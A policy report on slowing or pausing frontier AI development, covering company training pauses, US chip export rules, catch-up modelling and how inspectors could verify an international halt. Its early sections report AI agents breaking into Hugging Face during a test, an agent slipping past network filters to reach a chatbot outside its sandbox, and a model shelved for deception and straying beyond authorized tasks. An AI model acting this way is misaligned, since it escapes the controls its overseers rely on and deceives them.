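| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
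| US government | Chinese companies' unlicensed use of advanced chips in data centers abroad | Since November 19 |
| Anthropic | Text-prediction training of its next model | At least six weeks from November |

OpenAI's first pause in training followed two warnings. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On August 7, Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that the company was slowing development of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI gave both reasons on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that the pause covered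 only some reinforcement learning.

The September pause was broader. An agent in training had used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models and abandoned the affected training run, but ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept working, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*.

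So a single company can stop quickly without waiting for its rivals. But METR finds that time horizons double every 3.6 months, and 11 days is only about a tenth of that. Even if every developer had stopped completely for those 11 days, time horizons would have ended up only about 7% shorter.

OpenAI also shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, according to Reuters' September article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Competition therefore doesn't force a company to release every model it trains. But Astra's replacement arrived within about two months, so OpenAI delayed stronger AI rather than halting it.

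The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the US government can act against a leading developer without a new law. The Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal kept the models from users for 19 days, but it did not itself stop Anthropic's work on the next ones. It also would not have worked on open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

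Before the November chip rule, Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* explains that data centers supplying them with significant computing power now need licenses for advanced chips. Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That would be a large delay, but it is the company's worst-case forecast, and American companies would continue developing AI.

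Chip controls may also be less effective than they seem. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months, while halving its rate of copying adds 2.9.

If copying matters this much, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*. Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and worse methods to steal. But in Gan's simulations, one country acting alone could increase the overall risk. One limit on monthly risk cut the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raised the chance of one worldwide from 80% to 97%, because the follower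 could catch up at the most dangerous stage.

Anthropic's latest steps are small by its own standard. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h instead of stopping. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

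### How could inspectors verify a halt?

Inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are and what they are used for. Gan examines a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would have to make their research transparent.

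A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would start sooner and set stricter limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It would also ban research that could make the limits ineffective.

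Without a research ban, better methods would gradually make a fixed limit on training compute ineffective. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about half of Grok 4's training compute. But a research ban is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

Gan assumes that the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months during a pause. Under that assumption, the later a country starts cheating, the more chips it has to cheat with and the less time it needs to overtake a rival that has paused. The rival then has less time to discover the cheating and respond.

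| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monthly chance of detection needed | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | 0.70 |

Each country gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its own program after catching a cheater, the limit falls to 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the limit rises to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to them.

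These dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan made up, so they are not forecasts. The conclusion that verification gets harder is more dependable, but it assumes the number of chips keeps growing. A treaty that also froze the number of chips would remove this problem, although AI companies would then have no new capacity for their customers. Overtaking a rival that has paused may also matter less than the game assumes. In Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first when the pause ends on schedule. But Gan leaves out the risk that inspections expose military secrets, which is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

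### What the public and the governments want

Slower development appears to be popular in the United States. AP-NORC titled an October 2026 poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. Lovely adds that in the few polls that asked Americans whether they wanted superhuman AI, large majorities said no. But people who support rules or a slower pace do not necessarily support a complete halt, and opinions could change if a halt reduced people's savings or seemed to put China ahead.

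President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In September he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead, as Condon reported. On September 29 he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

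Trump's tone has since varied more than his policy. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

The companies are asking the government to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers, backed by government measures that change their incentives. Amodei wants legislation and tighter controls on chips for China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports both but complains that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while it calls for a slower pace.

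China's authorities have used stronger language about the danger of AI, but they have announced plans to regulate it, not halt it. On November 3 the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month, an essay from the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in an outlet that authoritative. The warning may reflect real fear, though a country that is behind in AI also has an interest in limits on the country ahead.

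When Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, they agreed to share information about AI's dangers, and the White House has taken steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help each government learn of accidents, but it would not let either one inspect the other's data centers.
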